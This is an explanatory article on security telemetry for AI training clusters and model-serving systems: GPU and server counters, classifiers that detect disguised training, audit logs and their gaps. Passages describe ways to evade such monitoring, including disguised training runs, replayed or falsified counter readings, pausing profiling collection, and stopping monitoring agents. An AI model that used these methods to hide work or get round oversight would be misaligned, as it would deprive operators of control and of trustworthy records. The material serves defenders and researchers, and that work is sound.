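# Security monitoring of AI training clusters and model-serving systems: what the telemetry shows and what it cannot show

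## Training clusters, serving systems and the records they leave

A training cluster is a group of servers that together adjust the numbers inside an AI model until it predicts its training data well. A serving system runs the finished model for the people and programs that use it. Both do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, chips that carry out thousands of multiplications at once. Both also continuously produce telemetry, which is measurements and records of their own operation, such as temperatures, logins, job starts, bytes sent and requests answered.

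Operators collect much of this telemetry to keep expensive hardware in use. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, advises them to begin by listing the domains in which "silent failure consumes GPU hours". Its list includes fans, power supplies, GPUs, network links, job queues and inference services. Security teams add their own records, mainly of logins, file reads and connections. How much they can learn from all these records depends on how each one is produced, which is easiest to see by following one job and one request through the machines.

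### One training job

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the infrastructure company Lablup, describes a moderate-sized cluster of 63 servers, called nodes, each with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, for a total of 504 GPUs. Sixty nodes are used for training, with three more on standby as spares. Within a node, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range connection. Each node also connects to three physically separate networks: InfiniBand for computation traffic, a second fast network for storage, and Ethernet for management. Training data and saved models are kept on shared storage that every node can read.

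A job begins when an engineer logs in and sends the scheduler a request that names a program, a number of GPUs and an account. Slurm is a common scheduler. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence uses it, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team's report on a family of six open models. The team shares its machines with other users, so it submits training runs under dedicated accounts, whose settings determine which jobs run first and which can displace jobs already running.

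The scheduler then looks for free nodes, and a large training job needs all of its nodes at once. Lablup's scheduler either grants all 60 nodes or leaves the request in the queue, because if some were missing, the job would deadlock when the others tried to set up communication. Once the scheduler has the nodes, it starts a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, on each one.

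Next the nodes load their data. When a session starts on the Lablup cluster, they read from storage at about 230 GB per second in total, and each node fills its memory with some 200 GB over about 25 minutes. Storage traffic then drops to almost nothing because the nodes read from their own memory. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes a different pattern in the training of the Apertus models, where the data loaders depend on many small reads. The loaders use faster storage than the saved models, which arrive as long sequential writes.

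Training itself proceeds in steps. In each step the cluster takes a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words); for the largest K2-Horizon model a batch comes to about 34 million tokens. In the forward pass the model predicts each next token, and a single number, the loss, measures how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass the GPUs work out the gradient: for every adjustable number in the model, how the loss would change if that number moved a little. The simplest update rule is

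w ← w − η·g

where w is one of the adjustable numbers, g its gradient and η a small step size. Real training uses more elaborate rules of the same kind.

Each GPU processes different text, so at every training step the GPUs must exchange gradients over InfiniBand before updating the model, and all of them wait for the slowest. The network cards use remote direct memory access (RDMA) to move this data directly between the memories of different machines, bypassing the kernel, the core of the operating system.

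The training job periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from which training can resume. The K2 Team's job writes one about every 250 steps, and a scheduled task then copies finished checkpoints out of the cluster to Amazon's S3 cloud storage. On the Lablup cluster, the job writes a checkpoint roughly every two hours and 13 minutes during the main phase of training. Each node writes about 20 GB, and the GPUs pause briefly during the write. Hardware fails often enough at this scale that both teams use software to restart failed jobs from a checkpoint, so it is ordinary for a large job to start at three in the morning without anyone launching it.

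### One user request

A request to a model usually begins in a customer's program, which sends a prompt over the internet with an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer. The prompt arrives at a gateway, a server without GPUs, which checks the key, counts the request against the customer's limits and adds it to a queue.

The request goes from the queue to an inference engine such as vLLM, which runs the model on the GPUs. The engine loads the model from storage when it starts and keeps it in GPU memory. A big model needs several GPUs. For example, the largest K2-Horizon model takes up 758 GB, and the team trained it on GPUs that hold 141 GB each. The engine processes many customers' requests at the same time to use the GPUs efficiently.

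The model server handles each request in two phases. During prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, and during decoding it produces the reply one token at a time, feeding each new token back in to get the next. Prefill needs mostly arithmetic, while memory speed limits decoding (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *gpu_ext*). The tokens travel back through the gateway to the customer's program, which displays them as text.

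When the model works as an agent, some of its output consists of commands, such as to run a script or fetch a web page. Separate software executes each command, often inside an isolated environment called a sandbox, and returns the result to the model as new input.

### Event, metric and trace

NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Observability* sorts the records of an AI data centre into logs, metrics and traces, which come from applications, infrastructure and network equipment. A log is a running file of events, each recording one identifiable thing that happened at one time. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, calls event logs "records of system occurrences". The example below is in the format of Kubernetes, a widely used system for placing containers on machines. Its fields are among those listed in Google Cloud's *Kubernetes audit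 logs*, but the values are invented, as they are in the two samples after it.

```
{ "kind": "Event", "level": "Metadata", "verb": "create",
  "user": { "username": "trainer-07" },
  "sourceIPs": [ "10.20.4.17" ],
  "objectRef": { "resource": "pods", "name": "pretrain-worker-12" },
  "requestReceivedTimestamp": "2026-10-05T09:14:02Z" }
```

The account trainer-07, working from a machine at the address 10.20.4.17, created a pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes places on a machine.

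A metric is a number sampled at intervals. This one gives the power draw of a single GPU in watts:

```
2026-10-05T09:14:30Z  DCGM_FI_DEV_POWER_USAGE{node="gpu-12", gpu="3"}  687.4
```

DCGM is NVIDIA's software for reading GPU counters across a fleet; NVML, a related interface, does the same on one machine. Lablup samples every 30 seconds and collects about 751 distinct metrics. A GPU reading identifies the chip but not the user. Only the scheduler's records link the chip to a job and the job to an account.

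A trace follows one request through several services. It consists of spans, each covering one piece of the work, and OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, from the project that maintains the common open standard for telemetry, gives the example of a web request that passes through a gateway, a backend service and a database. For a model request a trace might look like this:

```
trace 7c41  span a1  parent none  gateway    09:14:31.002  to  09:14:33.871
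trace 7c41  span b2  parent a1    queue      09:14:31.009  to  09:14:31.240
trace 7c41  span c3  parent a1    inference  09:14:31.240  to  09:14:33.866
```

The spans share a trace number, so an engineer can link them and see that the request waited 0.23 seconds in the queue and then spent 2.6 seconds in the inference engine. The trace records those 2.6 seconds as a single line, with no detail about what happened inside the engine.

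### Why software leaves events

Conventional security monitoring relies on the fact that a program can change its own memory freely but must go through other software to reach anything else. It has to call the operating-system kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to another machine. It has to present a credential to an identity service to log in, and send a request to the provider to fetch an object from cloud storage. The kernel, the identity service and the provider can each record who made a request and when.

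The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, and a list of the data defenders need to detect them. The list includes new logon sessions, executed commands, file access, new network connections, objects retrieved from cloud storage and calls to the operating system's interfaces. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, an official guide, similarly advises practitioners on what to feed into a SIEM, the system that stores and searches security records and raises alerts. It starts with software agents on individual computers, then covers network devices and the servers that check Windows logins. OpenTelemetry likewise describes traces as holding events that "cross process, network and security boundaries".

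An event at a boundary is recorded only if someone has turned recording on. Kubernetes passes every administrative request through one server, which is an ideal place to record who did what. But according to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, this server logs no events unless the administrator supplies a policy file. The policy can limit a record to metadata (user, time, action, object) or include the full content of the request.

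This pattern has served defenders well because most of the ways a program can harm an organisation require it to access something, such as a document, a password store or an external machine. Arithmetic on numbers already in memory leaves no event record, but that rarely matters for ordinary software.

### Weights and activations

With an AI model the arithmetic is where the behaviour comes from. A language model is, in the main, a long series of matrix multiplications arranged in layers. In simplified form, one layer computes

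h = f(W·x)

where x is a list of numbers representing the input, W is a matrix, f is a fixed function and h is the result, which becomes the input of the next layer. The entries of all the matrices W are the weights. Training adjusts them, and they determine what the model does. The intermediate results h are the activations, which the model computes afresh for every input.

The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up the 758 GB mentioned above. A token passes through the model's 61 layers as a list of 6,144 numbers, which gives about 375,000 activations per token even if one counts only each layer's output. Weights are kept as files for months, and anyone who reads or copies them from storage crosses a security boundary. A checkpoint holds the weights and often also the optimizer's state, the running averages that training needs to continue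 smoothly. A thief who only wants to run the model does not need the optimizer's state. Activations stay in GPU memory for a fraction of a second, or for the length of a reply if the engine keeps them for reuse, and serving systems do not normally save them.

Computing with either crosses none of the boundaries above. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) traces how a program hands work to an NVIDIA GPU. At the start, the program calls the operating-system kernel, which maps some of the GPU's control registers into the program's memory. After that, the driver code inside the program submits work without involving the operating-system kernel. It writes commands into a buffer, queues a pointer to them, and writes to a register called the doorbell. The GPU then fetches the commands and runs them. To see the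 commands, Yan and colleagues had to modify NVIDIA's driver and set a hardware watchpoint that stopped the program at every write to the doorbell.

Monitoring tools in the operating system have the same limitation. Many of them use eBPF, which runs small checking programs inside the operating-system kernel. Used from the host, eBPF leaves the GPU "a black box", in the words of Zheng and colleagues, because it can trace commands to the driver but cannot observe the state of the computation on the chip. A training job therefore leaves a burst of events when it starts, more when it writes a checkpoint, and in between mostly metrics of GPU activity and power draw. A model with tampered weights leaves the same kind of record, since it performs the same multiplications on different numbers.

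### The risks

Operators want their telemetry to reveal at least seven kinds of trouble, and some of these cross far more boundaries than others.

- Stolen compute. Somebody runs work of their own on the cluster's GPUs, for instance an outsider with a stolen credential or an employee who mines cryptocurrency. The work needs a job or at least a process.
- Stolen weights. Somebody copies a checkpoint out of the organisation and so gets the model without the cost of training it, and without the controls that the serving system places around it.
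- Intrusion. An outsider gains access to machines or accounts, whatever the purpose. Conventional monitoring grew up around this one.
- Misuse by customers. A customer with a valid key uses the model for something harmful, such as writing malware. Every login and connection involved is legitimate, and the harm is in the text.
- Agents that leave their assigned environment. A model with permission to run commands reaches systems outside its sandbox. It may do so with credentials that the operator gave it.
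- Poisoned data. An attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model learns something its developers did not intend. The data loader reads the planted file like any other.
- Altered weights. Somebody edits the weights directly or trains them further in secret, perhaps to install a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. This may take no more than one write to one file.

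### What each source can show

The table lists the main sources of telemetry and the questions a security team can hope to answer from them. Several of the tools appear in NVIDIA's guide or on Lablup's cluster. The control plane is the set of interfaces that change a system's configuration, while the data plane carries the system's data. The questions in the control plane row follow the list in Kubernetes' documentation.

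| Source | Kind of record | Question for the security team |
|---|---|---|
| GPU counters (NVML, DCGM) | Metrics | How busy is each GPU, how much power does it draw, has it reported a fault? |
| Server counters | Metrics | How much processor time, memory, disk and network does each node use? |
| InfiniBand and Ethernet port counters | Metrics | How much data has each link carried, and with how many errors? |
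| Scheduler and job records | Events | Which account ran which job, on which nodes, for how long? |
| Process and container records | Events | Which programs started on a machine, and under which user? |
| Control-plane audit log | Events | Who changed what, when, and from where? |
| Storage and credential access records | Events | Which account read, copied or overwrote a checkpoint or a dataset? |
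| Network flow records | Events | Which machines exchanged data, when, and how much? |
| Gateway and request logs | Events | Which customer sent which requests, and what came back? |
| Request traces | Traces | Which services did a request pass through, and how long did each take? |

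## GPU and server counters, and what can be inferred from them

Every modern NVIDIA GPU has temperature and power sensors, along with circuits that count memory errors and activity. The driver reads them and passes the values to NVML, which an ordinary program can query without administrator rights. DCGM collects the same readings and adds more detailed ones. These readings are mainly for maintenance. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* explains why the company's fleet-monitoring agent collects each item, and most of the reasons concern performance, capacity and failing parts. A security team has to infer from the readings whether a GPU is doing the work it is supposed to do.

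### The basic readings

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine NVML readings: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the rest of the server. Polling them once a second does not measurably slow the job.

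Most people look at utilization first, and it is easy to misread. It gives the percentage of time that a GPU kernel, a program that runs on the GPU, was active. A kernel that uses a small part of the chip counts as much as one that uses all of it, and the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* warns that the figure can stay high during overhead. Memory in use can be more informative. An inference engine keeps its model loaded between requests, so a GPU with 100 GB in use and almost no power draw probably holds a model that nobody is querying.

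GPU error reports come from the memory and the driver. GPU memory has an error-correcting code (ECC) that repairs single-bit flips and detects double-bit flips but can't repair them. DCGM counts both, along with the rows of memory that the GPU has replaced with spares. The driver reports faults as numbered XID errors. XID 79, for example, means that the driver has lost contact with the GPU. Most of these reports indicate worn or overheated hardware, and they don't cover arithmetic errors that no check detects.

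NVIDIA's agent also keeps an inventory of each machine, including GPU serial numbers, driver and firmware versions, and the time of the last boot. A changed serial number means someone has swapped a card, and an unexplained reboot or an older firmware version is worth investigating.

### Profiling counters

DCGM can also read the GPU's more detailed profiling counters. A GPU contains many small processors called streaming multiprocessors (an A100 has 108), which include tensor cores, circuits that specialise in matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's *Profiling* describes counters for the fraction of time in which the multiprocessors had work assigned, the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores or the memory were active, and the rate of traffic over NVLink and PCIe. When NVIDIA ran a matrix-multiplication test on an A100, the counters showed about 93% tensor-core activity and no memory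 activity. Such a reading suggests matrix arithmetic, and so probably AI.

These counters slow the job very little. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* explains that reading them requires administrator rights and that in Run:ai, NVIDIA's platform for managing shared GPUs, somebody has to switch them on first. Some GPUs cannot read every counter at once, so DCGM reads them in turn and estimates the missing values, which produces false zeros at high sampling rates. Developer tools need the same circuits, so an engineer must pause DCGM's collection to profile a program, and this blanks the profiling readings for every GPU on the machine. Anyone with permission to pause collection can therefore create a gap in the record that looks like routine debugging.

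The profiling counters still do not identify which program is running, because they are "interval averages, not a kernel trace", in NVIDIA's words. The tool Nsight Compute measures individual GPU kernels, but Rahman and Tajdari cite an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300% for a monitoring scheme built on it. With that overhead, a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours, which is too slow for continuous use.

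### Readings from the server

The operating system keeps counters for the rest of the machine: processor load, memory, disk and network traffic. They help explain what a GPU is doing, since a job that reads heavily from disk is probably loading data or a model. They also show work that doesn't use the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari used a smart plug to measure the power a desktop computer drew from the wall. Ordinary AI and scientific jobs drew 68 to 80 W more than NVML reported for the GPU, while some disguised training jobs drew 180 to 230 W more because the disguise kept the main processor busy.

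Most servers also have a second, much smaller computer on the motherboard, called the baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own memory and network connection and keeps running when the operating system is down. Technicians can use it to switch the server on and off, update its firmware and view its screen. Monitoring software reads fan speeds, power-supply status and temperatures from the BMC through the standard interfaces Redfish and IPMI. NVIDIA tells operators to collect these readings alongside DCGM's because neither set can replace the other.

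The BMC is useful for security because its readings do not depend on the operating system. An intruder who takes over a server can stop the DCGM agent, but the BMC may still report high temperatures and fan speeds. The BMC is also a target. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) warn in the company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the effects "can be catastrophic" if the wrong people gain access to the BMC.

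### What one sample per second leaves out

DCGM samples the profiling counters once a second by default and ten times a second at most. Lablup's 30-second interval is closer to what a large cluster stores. A university computing centre in Göttingen archives a reading every ten minutes, so an eight-minute job can start and finish between two readings.

Profiling counters report averages, and even a one-second average covers more than a billion GPU clock cycles. Very different kinds of work can have the same average. In NVIDIA's example, 20% tensor core activity could mean that a fifth of the multiprocessors were fully active for the whole second, or that all of them were fully active for a fifth of it. Similarly, a gigabyte of traffic sent in one burst looks the same as a gigabyte sent evenly over the second. The order of events within the second is also lost. If a GPU finishes one batch,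 updates some weights and starts on the next, the record may hold a single number for all three steps.

Averages are still enough to tell many workloads apart. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (Benda, Kurshan and Franzon, 2026) reports this result for six simple programs run on an NVIDIA L40S GPU, with NVML sampled ten times a second.

| Program | Average power | Reported utilization | Processor clock |
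|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 44.6 W | 0% | varies up to 1,755 MHz |
| Stand-in for training | 348.9 W | 99.7% | 1,478 MHz |
| Stand-in for inference | under 90 W | 0% | 2,520 MHz |
| Stand-in for cryptomining | 87.2 W | 0% | 2,422 MHz |
| Copying GPU memory to the server | 33.6 W | 0% | 210 MHz |
| RowHammer, an attack on memory | 237 W | 100% | 2,520 MHz |

Four of the six programs show zero utilization, but the GPU is idle in only one of them. An alert for GPUs that are busy without a job would have missed the mining program if it had used utilization, but caught it if it had used power. RowHammer tries to flip bits by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows of memory, but the ECC counters stayed at zero throughout, so only the unusual combination of full utilization and moderate power revealed it.

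The copying program is meant to imitate the theft of a model, but its PCIe data look suspect. The program copied a gigabyte at a time in a loop, yet NVML reported outgoing PCIe traffic of 603 KB per second. At that rate a single copy would have taken almost half an hour, and the recording lasted five minutes. Either the counter missed nearly all of the traffic or the units are wrong. Benda and colleagues say that low power and raised PCIe traffic together identify the copying. On these figures, it is mainly the low power that distinguishes copying from inference, since their inference program showed slightly more outgoing traffic.

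All six programs were artificial, and each had the GPU to itself. On a real cluster, the most useful comparison is probably the simpler one between the power reading and the scheduler's records. A GPU that draws 300 W while the scheduler lists it as free is running something unaccounted for.

### Why training is recognizable

Even when every GPU has a legitimate job, a monitor may need to know what kind of job it is. Much of the research on this comes from AI governance, the effort to set and enforce rules on AI development. Several proposals would restrict large training runs or require reports on them but leave inference alone, so an inspector would need to know which of the two a cluster is doing. Operators also want to know whether a customer or employee is training a model on machines reserved for serving.

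The arithmetic of training gives it away. If the forward pass on a token takes F operations, the backward pass takes about 2F. Training therefore costs

F + 2F = 3F

per token, against F for inference, and uses roughly three times the energy. As Rahman and Tajdari put it, somebody who wants to hide training can move this energy around or train less, but cannot skip the backward pass and still have a gradient with which to update the weights.

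The weight update is also visible. The optimizer, the part of the program that applies the gradients, reads and rewrites many weights but does little arithmetic on each. Memory speed limits this phase, so tensor core activity and power briefly drop. Inference has no backward pass or weight update.

A high power reading alone is weak evidence of training, because a serving system can use just as much energy by processing more tokens. Rahman and Tajdari tested a similar shortcut, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it fetches from memory. They ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range typical of training. The prefill phase of language models was especially close to training. Monitors therefore have to distinguish training from other work by the pattern of readings over time.

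### Identifying training from nine readings

Rahman and Tajdari collected their nine readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptomining. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

They cut the readings into windows of up to a minute and described each window with 166 numbers, such as the average and spread of the power draw and how closely a signal resembled itself a few seconds earlier. They then classified the windows with a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a window and votes on its class.

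With 30-second windows, the forest was right 98.2% of the time. It recognized 98.9% of the windows from training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others, which could produce a steady stream of false alerts on a large serving fleet. It did almost as well with five-second windows. The researchers put all windows from a given run in either the training set or the test set, so the classifier could not score well by memorizing runs. The test set included disguised runs, but the classifier could learn from other runs with the same disguises.

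The approach carried over well to new hardware when the training data covered a variety of GPUs. Classifiers trained on eight GPU models and tested on a ninth were at least 99.4% accurate on undisguised work, but a classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often fell below 50% accuracy on data-centre chips.

Disguised training is harder to detect. Over five rounds, the researchers invented new ways to hide training and then retrained the classifier on them, ending up with 20 families of disguise. Once trained on a family, the classifier caught every example of it. Holding out a whole family and testing on it is more realistic, since a real evader would not supply samples in advance. In these tests, average detection was 95.2% across the families that did not exploit knowledge of the classifier, and 92.2% across all 20. For the worst family, the classifier detected only 42.6% of windows.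 In one round, evaders who could study the classifier's internals evaded it up to 94% of the time until the researchers retrained it.

The defenders did much better when training was spread over several GPUs, detecting at least 99.6% of it under every disguise tested. That is encouraging, since large models need many GPUs. But the experiments used at most eight GPUs in a single server, and all the disguises used ordinary machine-learning software. An evader who writes custom GPU kernels would have more control over the readings.

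### A current probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured a GPU's electricity use directly. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field around a wire, onto the power cable of one H200 NVL and recorded the coil's output ten million times a second. The coil registers changes in the current but not its steady level, so they worked mostly with the signal's frequencies.

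The researchers made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A random forest distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, and accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one in every 256 readings. A much cheaper instrument might therefore be enough, though it would still have to sample tens of thousands of times a second.

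Training was recognizable mainly by the dip in power during the optimizer update. The researchers arranged the jobs so that every training recording contained at least one complete update. A large run whose steps last longer than five seconds would need a longer recording.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%, depending on the model and the disguise. At the upper end, a job takes more than three times as long. When the classifier had learned from three of the disguises and was tested on the fourth, it caught at least 99% of the training in three cases and between 48% and 88% in the other. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised this to 98% or more, but the researchers wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so the result does not show how well the method would detect a new one.

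Comparing these results with the 42.6% from NVML gives only weak evidence that the probe is better at detecting disguised runs, because the disguises differ and the evaders in the earlier study's hardest case had studied the classifier they were up against. Gargiulo and Kulp also give the earlier study's average on unseen disguises as 98.2%, but that figure is its accuracy over the whole collection of runs. The average on unseen disguises is 92.2%.

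### The kind of work, not its content

Both studies sort work into broad classes. They can detect that a GPU is training a model without identifying the model, the training data or the purpose. Rahman and Tajdari regard this as an advantage, since a customer can accept monitoring that reveals nothing about its business.

Security teams cannot rely on GPU and server counters to reveal poisoned data or a backdoor. The duration and energy of a matrix multiplication depend mainly on the size of the matrices and the format of the numbers, so either attack should leave the readings nearly unchanged. Benda and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring based on counters and sensors may miss "silent backdoors". Their wider design adds modules meant to catch such cases, but their study did not evaluate those modules.

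Finer measurements of physical signals can reveal more than this. Gargiulo and Kulp list attacks that recovered a neural network's structure, and even its weights, from electromagnetic emissions. Some of these attacks work at long range. They are designed to extract secrets from a model, not to check whether the right weights are in use, and readings taken once a second would be far too coarse for either purpose.

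### Falsified counters

NVML readings pass through the driver and the operating system before they reach a monitoring program, so whoever controls those layers can change the readings. This is a minor problem for a cloud provider monitoring its customers, since the customers control only their own programs. It is a serious problem when the operator is the one being inspected, because the operator could replay readings from a harmless job while running a hidden one, and improving the classifier would not help. An intruder with administrator rights on a server can also change that server's readings.

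Rahman and Tajdari therefore state that their results hold only if the hardware protects the readings. They ask for a path from sensor to monitor that software cannot alter, and for each reading to be signed with a key inside the hardware and tied to a fresh random number so that old readings cannot be reused. They also want attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about the software and configuration it is running, to show that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that even the H100 has no built-in way to seal a log of its own use. Existing attestation can verify the GPU's firmware and settings, but not a power reading.

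An external probe avoids the software, but it has to belong to the inspector and be protected against tampering. The inspector also needs physical access to the operator's building and, in Gargiulo and Kulp's view, probably a continuous presence there. Their study covered one cable on one GPU, while a cluster like Lablup's has 504 GPUs.

Monfared and colleagues try a third approach for cases where neither the server nor the GPU can be trusted. A verifier sends the GPU a task that includes a fresh random number and measures how long the answer takes. If hidden work is occupying the chip, the answer comes late. The tasks include a brute-force search, a large matrix multiplication for the tensor cores, and a chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result, so extra processors cannot speed it up.

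Their fourth task tests the memory. The verifier first fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and later asks, at an unpredictable moment, for a calculation that uses all of it. An operator who has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model must fetch it back, which adds a delay of about

ΔT ≈ S/B

where S is the amount of data and B the speed of the PCIe connection. For 8 GB over a third-generation connection with 16 lanes, which carries at most about 15.8 GB per second, the delay is half a second. That is long enough to notice over a network.

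The researchers tried the search task on an NVIDIA T4, a small data-centre GPU, with language models running beside it. Answers slowed with a model that took up 2 GB of memory and slowed further with one that took up 9 GB. Search times vary a lot by chance, so the verifier needs many of them. The three calculation tasks also use power that the operator would rather use for its own work. The memory test uses less because it runs only now and then. Monfared and colleagues describe all four as rough indicators and do not claim proof. Genuine NVML readings distinguish training from inference well, but a late answer shows only that something is using the GPU.

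### Confidential computing

The main use of attestation on GPUs today is confidential computing, a mode in which some of the counters are unavailable. A customer's software runs in an encrypted virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the cloud provider cannot read, and the protection extends to the GPU. The customer checks the attestation before sending its model and data.

Detailed counters would weaken this protection, because a provider that could see how hard each part of the chip was working might infer something about the program or its data. Security researchers call this a side-channel attack. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA therefore disables the hardware performance counters that developer tools use to measure code on the GPU. According to ACM Queue, the hardware enforces this. DCGM's profiling readings also come from hardware counters, so an operator will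 probably lose them too. The BMC is also limited to what the white paper calls an "anonymous card health-only level of detail".

Developers can choose a separate mode, CC-DevTools, which keeps the encryption but leaves the counters on. A provider cannot secretly switch a customer to this mode, because the attestation report shows it and, according to NVIDIA's 2024 release notes, a GPU in this mode fails attestation.

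The protection also slows training and inference, although estimates differ and come from companies with a commercial interest. Tinfoil (2026), which offers confidential computing for AI, measured an 18% to 32% loss of training throughput on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. In its inference tests, the wait for each new token grew by about 1% with software adapted to the mode and by more than 100% in the worst case. NVIDIA reports minimal losses for steady inference on its newer Blackwell Ultra. For a security team, the lost visibility is probably a bigger drawback than the lost speed. A provider that rents out confidential machines can still tell whether a card is healthy, but loses much of the evidence of what it is doing. A probe on the power cable would presumably still work, since the white paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats the mode is meant to stop.

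### Readings that disappear

Counters also disappear when hardware fails. Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026), in *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, studied this at the GWDG, the Göttingen computing centre mentioned above. They started with 69 GPU incidents that the operators logged between January 2025 and February 2026, then focused on seven in which GPUs had "fallen off the bus", the fault reported as XID 79. Five of the seven had complete records.

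In these five cases, temperature, power and utilization gave little or no stable warning. The readings looked ordinary until some or all of the GPU's data stopped arriving. Software on the server may keep answering requests and reporting the GPUs that still work, so a dashboard that checks only whether the server responds can still show the server as healthy. On 12 June 2025, one server's GPU readings stopped at about 7:30 a.m., and the centre's regular health check did not catch the fault until many hours later.

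The researchers then built detectors that also tracked the monitoring system itself, such as how many readings arrived each time and how long they took to collect. With the number of alerts capped, the best of these gave an average warning of seven ten-minute windows, compared with about two for the best detector that used GPU readings alone. These warnings preceded unusual temperature patterns rather than GPU detachments. The researchers used the patterns as a substitute for failures because exact failure times were missing. For detachments, the study supports only faster discovery, and five incidents on two servers are limited evidence even for that.

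The main difficulty for a security team is that a missing reading has many possible causes. The GPU may have failed, the monitoring agent may have crashed, an engineer may have paused the profiling counters, or an intruder may have stopped the agent to hide a job. These can look identical in the counter data, so any gap should raise an alert. The BMC can then show whether the machine is still drawing power, and the server's process and job records may show who was using it.

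## Process, container and job records

GPU counters identify a chip, but not the program using it or the person who started that program. To find those, a security team needs records from the node's operating system and from the orchestrator, the software that places jobs on nodes. Most clusters use Slurm or Kubernetes. The samples in this section show how each would record the same imaginary training job, and include two records from the node itself.

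### One job in four records

Slurm's accounting database lists jobs and, under each job, its steps, which are the programs launched within it. The command `sacct` prints them:

```
JobID    User        Account   JobName  NNodes  NodeList     Start                State
88213    trainer-07  pretrain  run12    60      gpu-[01-60]  2026-10-05T09:14:05  RUNNING
88213.0              pretrain  python3  60      gpu-[01-60]  2026-10-05T09:14:09  RUNNING
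```

The first line links an account to 60 nodes and a start time. Slurm adds the end time and exit status when the job finishes.

The Kubernetes records of the job begin with the audit event shown earlier, in which trainer-07 creates the pod pretrain-worker-12. Kubernetes then starts the pod's container on a node, where the operating system can record the program running inside it.

Linux has a built-in audit system for this, and a background service, auditd, saves its records to disk. The administrator lists the files and system calls of interest, a system call being a program's request to the operating-system kernel. Starting a program is system call 59 on most servers, so a shortened record of the job looks like this:

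```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1791191649.318:48211): syscall=59 success=yes
  pid=21904 auid=4294967295 uid=0 exe="/usr/bin/python3"
type=EXECVE msg=audit(1791191649.318:48211): argc=4
  a0="python3" a1="train.py" a2="--config" a3="run12.yaml"
```

The record contains the full command line but doesn't name trainer-07 or the pod. The auid field is meant to hold the account that originally logged in. Here a background service started the container and nobody logged in to the node, so the field is empty, as the long number indicates. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) points out that auditd is older than containers and has no fields for them.

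Newer sensors use eBPF. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that these small programs can run whenever execution enters or leaves a chosen function of the operating-system kernel, and can read the function's arguments. They can also attach to security hooks, the points at which the operating-system kernel checks whether to allow an operation. Sysdig, Tracee and Tetragon are widely used sensors of this kind. A shortened Tetragon event for the same program might look like this:

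```
{ "process_exec": { "process": { "pid": 21904, "uid": 0,
    "binary": "/usr/bin/python3",
    "arguments": "train.py --config run12.yaml",
    "pod": { "namespace": "pretrain", "name": "pretrain-worker-12" } } },
  "node_name": "gpu-12", "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:09Z" }
```

An analyst can search the Kubernetes audit log for the pod name and find that trainer-07 created the pod. With auditd alone, the analyst would have to work out which container process 21904 belonged to, which is difficult once the container is gone.

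### How much the orchestrator keeps

A Kubernetes audit policy is a list of rules, and the first rule that matches a request sets the level of detail logged for it. The table shows what each of the four levels records when someone creates a pod.

| Level | What Kubernetes records |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Metadata | The account, time, action and name of the pod |
| Request | The same, plus the pod's full specification, including its container image, command and environment variables |
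| RequestResponse | The same, plus the server's reply |

According to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, the audit level for a request that matches no rule is None. A log at the more detailed Request level can itself become a store of credentials, because engineers often put passwords in environment variables. The example policy in Kubernetes' documentation records pod changes in full but only the metadata for secrets, the objects that hold passwords and keys.

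Kubernetes can also lose events when it forwards them to another server. It buffers up to 10,000 by default and drops any that overflow. A stricter mode rejects a request if Kubernetes cannot log its arrival. This keeps the record complete, but a logging fault can then block administration of the cluster.

Slurm also records no accounting data unless the administrator configures storage for it, according to *Accounting and Resource Limits* by SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm. Separate settings turn off job records, step records or measurements of resource use. If the accounting database fails, Slurm queues new records and starts dropping them once the queue is full. Many sites also delete old records to keep the database manageable, so an investigator may find no records of last year's jobs.

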